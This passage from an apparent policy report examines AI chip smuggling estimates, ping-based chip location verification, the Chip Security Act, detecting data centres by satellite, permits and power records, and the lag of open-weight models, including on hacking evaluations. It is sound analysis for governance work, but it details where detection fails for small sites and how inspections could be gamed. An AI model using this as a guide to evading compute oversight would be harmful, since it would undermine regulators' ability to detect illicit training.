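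The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each. At the same price, the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips, for a total of roughly 500. Finding purchases this small in open records is impressive, and 500 chips is about the number that matters for small actors. But C4ADS could find these only because the chips crossed borders and public institutions bought some of them. A private company that buys 500 chips from a dealer in its own country leaves neither kind of record.

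Customs figures can also show where chips collect. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses worldwide customs and production data to estimate where AI chips are. A country that imports far more chips than its known data centres could hold would deserve a closer look. But the figures cannot identify who owns a particular chip.

Hidden trackers give the most direct evidence. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location devices in selected shipments they considered likely to be diverted (quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, 2025). A tracker can show where a suspicious shipment goes, which may be enough to identify everyone who handles it, but it can't help with shipments that nobody suspected.

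### Staff, money and rewards

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which receives all these leads, is a small agency. Its $191 million budget for fiscal year 2025 had to cover licensing as well as enforcement. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say that servers worth more than two and a half times that amount reached China within a few weeks. A Bloomberg article listed among the press coverage on CSET's website covers how staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at the bureau could slow American plans to export more AI chips.

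Paying insiders for information could help a small staff do more. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would give whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines the government collects because of their information, and protect them from retaliation. The bill was not among the three export-control bills in the defence package that Congress was considering in December 2026.

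Export law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction, so $510 million of diverted servers could in theory bring a fine of $1.02 billion and a reward of $102 million to $306 million. But the government can pay the reward only out of money it collects, and a shell company may have no money left to pay the fine.

Rewards work better than inspections for small cases. Inspectors need to make many more visits to find 100 chips than to find 10,000, but a single warehouse worker may know about either. For 100 chips worth $3 million, the maximum fine would be $6 million and the reward between $600,000 and $1.8 million, which would still tempt most people. A close-knit group may have no outsider who knows about the chips, and the staff reports that Baker and colleagues propose have the same weakness. If someone secretly trains a model in the United States without breaking any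 law, there is also no fine from which to pay a reward.

### How many chips got through

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. As of early 2026, they equaled the computing power of one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers. Nobody counted the chips, so researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, have built statistical models from the more than ten smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Together, these schemes set a minimum for the total.

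The difficulty is deciding how much to add for undetected smuggling. If K is the number of chips in known schemes and h is the share of all smuggled chips that remains hidden, the total is:

total = K ÷ (1 − h)

If half of the smuggled chips are hidden, the total is twice the known number, and if 90% are hidden, it is ten times as large. Feldgoise uses these two percentages to explain why the estimates are so uncertain. No one can observe the hidden share directly, and better enforcement raises the known number even if smugglers move no more chips than before.

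Much of the estimate of 450,000 chips seems to rest on smuggling that has not been documented. At $30,000 per chip, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy at most 83,000 chips, or 18% of the estimate, and prosecutors have not said how many of those servers ended up in China. The other known cases appear to be much smaller. An earlier CNAS estimate for 2024 alone ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. The 450,000 figure suggests that smuggling is a large business, but it is too uncertain to show whether enforcement is improving from year to year.

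Even by a low estimate, there are enough chips for a large training run outside American control. If one owner brought together just 1% of the 450,000, those 4,500 chips could reach the EU threshold in about 64 days.

### Measuring distance with a signal

A chip's owner could falsify the location the chip reports, so ping-based location verification instead measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. The method relies on "landmark servers", which are trusted computers at known locations. A landmark server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key that proves its identity, and the server times the round trip. Grunewald describes the method this way in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

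Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so a round trip of t seconds gives:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 × t ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. A cautious inspector might instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, because no signal can travel faster.

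| Fastest round trip | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is. Real cables do not run in straight lines, networks get congested, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has copied its key, but a slow reply is much weaker evidence that it has moved. The landmark can send many messages and use the fastest reply, which removes most of the effect of congestion.

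The method is better at ruling places out than at finding a chip. Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province. If a chip that should be in Malaysia responds to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in China, even by the stricter measure. A landmark in Hanoi is less useful for ruling out China because the city is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. The chip would have to respond within about 1.4 milliseconds through fibre, or 0.9 by the stricter measure. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* includes a case study of Japan and China.

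Location verification would need little new equipment. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, chips already have the hardware to communicate, so Nvidia would need only a firmware update. The same article cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. A firmware update is harder to deliver to chips that smugglers have already sold, and the owners of those chips have good reason not to install it.

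A chip must also be switched on and connected to respond. A missing response could mean that the owner has disconnected the chip, but it could also mean a power cut, a repair or a spare part on a shelf. If 1% of a million exported chips stopped responding each month for innocent reasons, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have 10,000 queries a month to handle, and it makes only about 1,500 checks a year. Grouping the chips by site would greatly reduce the number of queries, since one power cut can disconnect a whole building. But a regulator would have to decide in advance how long a chip may go without responding before someone has to explain why.

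### What CSET tested

Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the method with its alternatives in a 2026 report. They looked at five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning (GPS), ping timing, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

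They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. A video, for instance, can be staged, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner could now use AI to create the video feed. This weakness is serious because video would otherwise be attractive to an agency with few inspectors abroad.

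The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each, they estimated what inspections and ping-based verification would cost and how many diverted chips each method would detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. The researchers still recommend a small number of inspections alongside the pings, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

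This is a strong result about relative cost, but it comes from a model. Each of the ten million scenarios is a set of assumptions, and a mistake in how the model represents smuggling would affect all of them. How many smuggled chips a system can find also depends heavily on how many there are, which nobody knows. Feldgoise also says that ping-based verification has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. Its more certain benefits are that it would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money to defeat it.

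Inspections may be cheap enough. Grunewald's figure comes to 840 inspections a year per million chips. Even at an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost $8.4 million a year, or $8.40 per chip. It is harder to find enough inspectors who can recognise a deception and are allowed into the building. They could use pings to decide where to go first.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the version introduced in May 2025 called for location verification within 180 days, followed by a study of further security features. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without permission.

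The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for each chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has diverted the chip. Commerce would choose from about four kinds, including ping-based verification and periodic inspections, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

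Which methods Commerce accepts matters more than the deadline. Besides pings and inspections, the act would let companies simply attest to where their chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Commerce accepted attestations alone, it would learn little that it could not already find out by asking sellers. CSET advises allowing any method that meets its four criteria, which at present would leave pings and physical inspections.

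Rehman, who claims no legal experience, makes a good point about the word "periodic". An owner who knows when an inspector will arrive can prepare for the visit. The committee's text does not require random or short-notice inspections, but the sampling formulas Shavit used depend on randomness. Commerce could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

In December 2026 the act became part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House had approved an earlier version of that bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that the two chambers had negotiated. Neither chamber had voted on it by then, though the House could do so that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

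The negotiated bill includes three chip measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and similar ones to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, though Shepardson and Freifeld report, citing a former White House official, that negotiators softened it. They describe the third, the Chip Security Act, as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Negotiators may have changed its March wording too.

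The same former official, Chris McGuire, said the bill would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. The Remote Access Security Act would only authorise the department to do so.

In 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort, with White House support, to remove a measure similar to this package from the defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The bills gained support after lawmakers questioned Huang about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and whether he had knowingly helped divert chips. Huang denies sharing sensitive information with her. The scandal seems to have made location checks harder to oppose, though it doesn't show whether they work.

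### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", Newsroom America reports. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

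Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is not the best evidence. But AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia has acknowledged it could build a system to send limited data, including a chip's location. Developers have also demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer. The basic feature therefore seems feasible. The complaint that it is untested is fairer, since a demonstration is very different from monitoring millions of chips belonging to thousands of owners.

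The committee's text already makes some allowance for this by requiring reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. This should reassure manufacturers, but it also gives Commerce an excuse to accept a weak method if a company persuades it that a better one is impractical.

Nvidia's public slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a hacker who learned how to use it could shut down a hospital's servers or a competitor's data centre. The act does not require one. Its text cannot be read as requiring features that hinder a chip's operation, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill. This largely answers the objection about kill switches, but it does less to reassure foreign customers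 who dislike the idea of an American agency overseeing their hardware. CSIS asks whether such controls would erode trust in American technology.

A better objection is that a chip's location does not show who is using it or for what purpose. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American cloud company or training a model for an intermediary with links to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. The article's claim that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale is less convincing, because the act would accept inspections and does not require live tracking of every chip. Location checks can enforce rules about where chips may go, but rules about who may use them need customer records, and rules about training need sensors or other evidence of what the chips are doing.

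### What the act leaves unseen at home

Under the committee's text, location checks start when a chip leaves the United States or moves within a foreign country. A chip that stays in the United States needs no check, whoever buys it. This gap also affects export enforcement, because smugglers can buy chips in the United States and are unlikely to declare the export that would trigger the requirement. Zheng, Kelly and English allegedly approached a company in California, and all four Florida defendants lived in the United States.

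Manufacturers might partly close the gap. If Nvidia puts the feature in every chip because that is simpler than making two versions, chips sold in the United States will have it too. A ping system could then find a domestic chip that was later moved abroad, but only if someone had switched on the feature and recorded where the chip should be. The act would not require either step for a domestic sale.

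| Buyer or user | What the Chip Security Act would show | What would remain unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian data centre with 5,000 new American chips | Whether the chips are still at the approved site | Who uses them and for what |
| American company with 500 chips in its own building in the United States | Nothing | The purchase, the location and the work |
| American buyer who secretly sends chips abroad | Nothing, unless the chips have the feature switched on | Probably the whole transfer, without a tip or trade data |
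| Foreign customer renting chips in Virginia | Nothing | The customer and the work |

Extending location checks to domestic sales would not be enough to find hidden training. An exported chip has an approved destination, so a reply from somewhere else is a reason to investigate. An American owner can legally move a chip from Texas to Ohio, so a ping could reveal a violation only if the law also required the owner to record the move in a chip registry. Even then, a group that registered its hundred chips honestly and kept them at the stated address would pass every location check while training any model it chose.

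## Observation from outside: finding data centres and smaller sites

Location checks need a list of chips, and nobody has one for chips sold and used within the United States, so an authority that suspects an unrecorded site has to look for the building. A large data centre needs a large power supply, and because computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, it also needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Outside observers have used these signs to find many of the world's biggest AI sites, but a site of the size a small firm might run looks much like any other commercial building.

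### Ten methods and who can use them now

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways for countries to detect forbidden training runs or data centres in other countries. Five need no help from the suspected country, three require it to admit inspectors, and two require special features in chips.

A government can probably get electricity data more easily at home than abroad. Wasil and colleagues expect that a foreign government might need espionage to get this data, whereas a domestic power company already has it in its billing system.

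| Method | What a national or local authority can do in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Buy them like anyone else, or send up a drone within the limits of search law |
| Whistleblowers | Take tips now; rewards usually need a new law |
| Energy monitoring | Ask the power company for records, within privacy law |
| Customs data | National agencies hold it, but it covers only chips that cross a border |
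| Financial intelligence | Banks report suspicious payments, but no rule singles out domestic purchases of AI chips |
| Data-centre inspections | Building and fire inspectors can check safety; state AI laws give them no power to count chips |
| Chip-factory inspections | Possible only where the factories are, and no help in finding a building |
| Inspections of developers | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to models from providers it knows about |
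| Chip location tracking | Before Congress for exported chips only |
| Reporting by the chip itself | Not yet available |

A city's best source is probably its own permit files. Data centres usually have diesel backup generators, which normally require an air-quality permit. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these permits can show how many generators a site has and how powerful each one is. Applications sometimes include blueprints and the owner's name.

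A permit is better evidence of a site's size than of who will use it, because the name on it may be only a holding company's. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes projects that stay behind opaque holding companies, such as Meta's "Wildcat LLC", for as long as possible.

### What shows from above

Unlike a warehouse, a modern AI data centre has cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Most of these features are visible in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The small fans on air-cooled chillers are visible only in sharper images. Deliveries are a poor clue because vehicles at a finished site show little more than that people work there.

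Images are very good for checking a known company's claims. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

A case in Memphis, Tennessee, is closer to local enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. In both cases the site's location was already known, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that satellite images are not well suited to finding data centres from scratch.

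Cost is a smaller obstacle. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one set covering a 1,000-square-kilometre city would cost at least $15,000. A police force could afford that, but it would still need someone to examine every roof.

Infrared images show heat, which is harder to hide than a building's purpose. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes images of the mine that the British company SatVu took at a resolution of 3.5 metres. A SatVu executive told the trade publication Payload that such images can show when a data centre turns on its cooling or a substation starts to emit heat, which would help to date the start of operations. But the mine uses 700 megawatts (MW), as much as 300,000 homes, so the images are little evidence that the method works on a small site.

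### Epoch AI's census

The best public record of what outsiders can find is Epoch AI's census of AI data centres. Epoch's researchers start with news reports, company announcements, social media posts and earlier databases. They then look for each site in satellite images and permit files, and sometimes find a neighbouring data centre they had not known about.

To estimate a site's size, they identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives the capacity of each unit:

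computing power supply = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power equipment. The researchers then infer the type of chip from the owner's known purchases, and divide the power supply by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW. Elsewhere, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the best available figure. This agreement somewhat overstates the model's accuracy because the researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same figures. Their further analysis suggests that 80% of estimates of a site's computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

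The researchers can make larger mistakes when they misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Even the usual error is large compared with a small training run. If the model estimates a site's power at 100 MW, an error factor of 1.4 means the true figure could be anywhere from 71 to 140 MW. The 29 MW between the estimate and the lower figure would power about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 1.2 kW each. An outside estimate therefore cannot reveal an undeclared run on 3,000 chips inside a big data centre. Detecting one would require meters at the site.

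The census began with 13 American sites (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*), and in November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide (404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). It now includes 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of power supply for computing. Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

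That is impressive coverage for a research institute that works mostly from public sources. Some of the other half may be missing only because the researchers give priority to the largest sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. But they also fail to find some sites. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Sites below 100 MW are also less likely to appear in the news, and the average site in the census has about 157 MW. Even at a site they have measured well, the researchers often cannot tell which company is using the chips.

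### Where the signs fade

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) work out how a site's outward signs change as it shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. The building could cover as little as 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A cooling tower would therefore make the site unusual, but in every million such buildings, about 30,000 would have one.

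A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images can reveal data centres down to about 10 MW, based mainly on one test. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in these images. It found every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to set a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could be concealed, although the largest would be difficult to hide.

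*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) covers smaller sites. It proposes a treaty under which governments would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The last column of the table lists the search tools it rates as very useful to a country searching its own territory.

| H100 chips | Power | Cooling visible outside | Very useful tools |
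|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellite and aerial images |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | The same, without the images |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, sting operations, watching the black market, paying owners to hand over or relocate chips |

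These ratings are untested judgements, but the pattern is plausible. Below 1,000 chips, every tool that Scher and colleagues rate highly depends on people or records. They never give electricity monitoring the top rating for domestic use, even at 100,000 chips.

They expect countries to register all clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. The smallest clusters would take up to two years. The timetable assumes that owners must declare their chips and that governments are alarmed enough to assign many inspectors, neither of which is true for a city detective investigating one suspicious warehouse.

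### Tracking chips or looking for buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues against relying on searching for buildings. Its main example is a site with 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote it, think this is probably too little power to reveal a hidden site. But those chips could reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 58 days at 40% utilization, and 20 such sites could work together on a much larger run if distributed training continues to improve.

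Better chips make the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing performance per watt rises about 1.6 times a year. After three years, the same computing power would need only:

6 MW ÷ 1.6³ ≈ 1.5 MW

They give two more reasons for tracking chips. First, it is more precise. By a 2024 estimate, more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, so inspectors who started with buildings would waste most of their visits and might have to enter sensitive government sites. Second, there are few chip factories, which is also the starting point for Shavit's registry.

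Their argument is strongest against a state that is hiding its own sites. They accept that focusing on data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, and they recommend using both approaches. That seems right, because chip tracking works poorly for chips already sold, and only a search can fill that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and they guess that about a million may remain unaccounted for after further work. A million chips would be enough for 200 sites with 5,000 chips each, or 10,000 groups with 100 each.

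The usual reply to the 6 MW example is that investigators can combine several signs. Cankaya argues in *Are you secretly training AI?* that an operator might mask its heat, power use or network traffic separately, but that combining these signs makes detection feasible at scale. The argument is theoretical, without data, and concerns large training sites. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar point about satellite images and electricity records, which they treat as independent sources.

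A simple example shows how much depends on that independence. Suppose a region has 100,000 commercial buildings, that images flag 3% of them for unusual cooling, and that electricity records flag 2% for high, steady demand. If the two signs were unrelated, both would flag:

100,000 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 60 buildings

Inspectors could visit a list of 60 buildings in a few weeks. But steady power demand and heavy cooling can have the same cause, as they do in a cold-storage warehouse. If half of the 2,000 buildings with steady demand also had unusual cooling, the list would have 1,000 entries. Requiring both signs also misses some real computing sites. If each sign catches 80% of them and the misses are unrelated, requiring both catches 64%.

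A third sign would help most if it were unrelated to refrigeration, such as a chip dealer's invoice or a tip from an electrician. Baker and colleagues point out that hiding a site from satellites may require specialist contractors and more accomplices, any of whom could report it.

### Capacity records kept for energy reasons

Some governments already collect lists of data centres to manage their electricity use. The most useful is the EU's, whose 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires a data centre to report every year if its installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, unless it serves only defence or civil protection. At 1.2 kilowatts per H100, that is about 420 chips. The rule would therefore miss a group with 100 chips but cover a company with 500 in its own building, which no compute threshold comes close to doing.

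A 2024 Commission regulation requires operators to report information including the site's owner, location, installed computing power and electricity use. They do not have to report how many AI chips are there or who rents them. The Commission publishes only combined figures and must keep the entries for individual sites confidential.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the information is already in the same institution. But neither the energy rules nor the AI Act gives the office a right to use individual entries to look for undeclared training. Such a right could be valuable, because the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document known or estimated energy consumption, and the office could check whether the two sets of figures are compatible. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s would use roughly this much electricity:

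290,000 chip-days × 24 hours × 1.2 kW ≈ 8.4 million kWh

That is about what 870 American homes use in a year, at the rate in the 6 MW example.

Someone hiding a site is unlikely to register it. National energy authorities could still compare the register with power companies' lists of large customers and ask about any computing site missing from it. Running an unregistered site above 500 kilowatts would break energy law whatever the site was computing, so the authorities would not first have to prove that anyone had trained a model.

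The United States has no equivalent. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys only a sample of commercial buildings, and federal law allows it to use the answers only for statistics. An AI regulator could use those statistics to learn how common a type of cooling is, but not which buildings have it.

In early 2024 the agency tried something closer to a census by ordering cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A mining company and a Texas trade association sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the emergency survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The case shows how quickly an industry can stop a survey, but it doesn't show that a survey of AI sites would be unlawful, because the dispute was partly about the emergency procedure.

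Grid rules apply only to very large electricity users. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, sets requirements for new customers that want at least 75 MW, enough to power more than 60,000 H100s. These include disclosures about duplicate requests and backup generators. The law is meant to protect the grid and gives AI regulators no special access to the information. For a site with 100 or 1,000 chips, the only electricity record is likely to be the local power company's customer file.

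### Illegal cryptocurrency mines

Police and power companies have years of experience with cryptocurrency mines, which are rooms of machines that repeat a calculation day and night to earn digital coins. Like AI chips, these machines run hot, need a lot of power and fit in an ordinary building.

In May 2021 West Midlands Police raided an industrial unit in Sandwell, England, expecting to find a cannabis farm. People had been visiting at all hours, wiring and ventilation ducts were visible, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. Officers found about 100 cryptocurrency mining machines. These typically draw more than a kilowatt each, so the site's power use would have been similar to that of a hundred H100s. The local power company then found that someone had bypassed the electricity meter.

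The raid shows that a site of this size can attract attention without a chip registry or a satellite. But the police were looking for something else, and they had several clues besides heat. A quiet tenant with a plausible business might not have given them enough for a warrant.

The numbers are much larger in Malaysia, where the energy ministry said in November 2025 that the national power company had found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for cryptocurrency mining since 2020, at a cost of about $1.1 billion. That averages around $80,000 per site, which at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour buys 800,000 kWh, enough to run about 76 H100s for a year. A power company can evidently find thousands of computing sites of the size a small AI group might use.

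It finds them mainly because they steal. A meter at a neighbourhood substation measures all the electricity that flows out, and the customers' meters measure what they pay for:

unexplained loss = electricity supplied − electricity billed

The company can use a large loss to decide which streets to search. If an AI group pays its bills, its electricity is counted as both supplied and billed, so it adds nothing to the loss. The Malaysian total also leaves out miners who paid, so it cannot show how many paying sites the company would have noticed.

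An AI group also has less reason than a miner to steal electricity. Electricity is usually a miner's largest running cost, whereas chips account for most of the cost of AI. A hundred H100s running for 100 days would use about 290,000 kWh, which would cost $29,000 at the same price. Renting those chips at $2 an hour each would cost $480,000. Few people who can afford the chips would risk being caught by the power company to save 6% of the rental cost.

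Cryptocurrency mines that pay for their power are easier to find when they are big. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the EIA's count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of at least 75 MW each. The pattern is the same as in Epoch AI's census. Researchers can find very large sites through public information, but small ones mostly come to light through theft, complaints or luck.

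Even officers who enter a building may not be able to tell what the machines are for. In July 2021 Ukraine's security service announced that it had found an illegal cryptocurrency mine in Vinnytsia, with thousands of games consoles on racks. The Ukrainian newspaper *Delo* later reported that the consoles had been earning virtual currency in a football video game. It would be even harder for an officer to work out how a hundred AI chips in a warehouse were being used.

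## Measurements of models: what small actors can do below the thresholds

If a detective finds a hundred AI chips in a warehouse, the owner is more likely to be running somebody else's model than training a new one. The chips would need about eight years of training to reach even the EU threshold, but they could run a downloaded model the same afternoon. How much dangerous capability compute monitoring misses therefore depends mostly on how good downloadable models are. As of late 2026, they are a few months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights.

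### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually express the gap as a length of time. They take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model that scored as well, and count the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open model had improved on Kimi. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

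Open models' lag grows until the next open release, then drops, so a figure for a single day can mislead. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

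These averages may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because a developer can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident.

A model's hacking skill matters more to the police than its general ability. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked this skill since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind frontier models in hacking. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

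AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in two ways. On 70 short tasks, some suited to people with over ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which takes 32 steps to complete and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what either model could do against a well-protected company.

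Later measurements agree fairly well. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported that, on three new networks with stronger security, Kimi matched a closed Anthropic model from June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

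AISI concludes that the gap between closed and open models has broadly held while open models have become more skilled. The rise in skill matters more to a police force. In spring 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A steady lag means that open models are now making the same jumps.

### What fits on a desk

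The best open model is too big for a desktop computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Even if each weight takes up only half a byte, the file is about 1,500 gigabytes. Chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would have to share it:

1,500 ÷ 80 ≈ 19 chips

At $2 per chip-hour, 19 chips cost $38 an hour to rent, which a single person could afford for a few days. A group with a hundred chips could run several copies of the model.

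Smaller models run on much cheaper machines. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests of a model with 27 billion weights on several desktop computers. The fastest for a single user cost about $4,000 and produced 19.8 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word). That is faster than most people read, but slow for a long automated attack. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network, and this desktop would need almost two months to generate that many. The real time would be shorter because much of the total is input, which the computer processes faster than it generates output.

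The best measurement of such models' abilities is more than a year old. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the leading ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on a general index in December 2024, and a model with about 31 billion weights scored 53 less than eight months later. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular tests, so small models may lag further behind in real use.

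If the same lag still applied in December 2026, a model running on a desktop computer could match the leading models from sometime between December 2025 and June 2026. This estimate is reasonable for general questions but a poor guide to hacking, because Epoch AI's comparison did not test hacking and small models may be unable to sustain long attacks.

### The computing power each activity needs

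For an ordinary language model with N weights that processes D tokens of text, two standard approximations give the computation:

training ≈ 6 × N × D

running ≈ 2 × N × D

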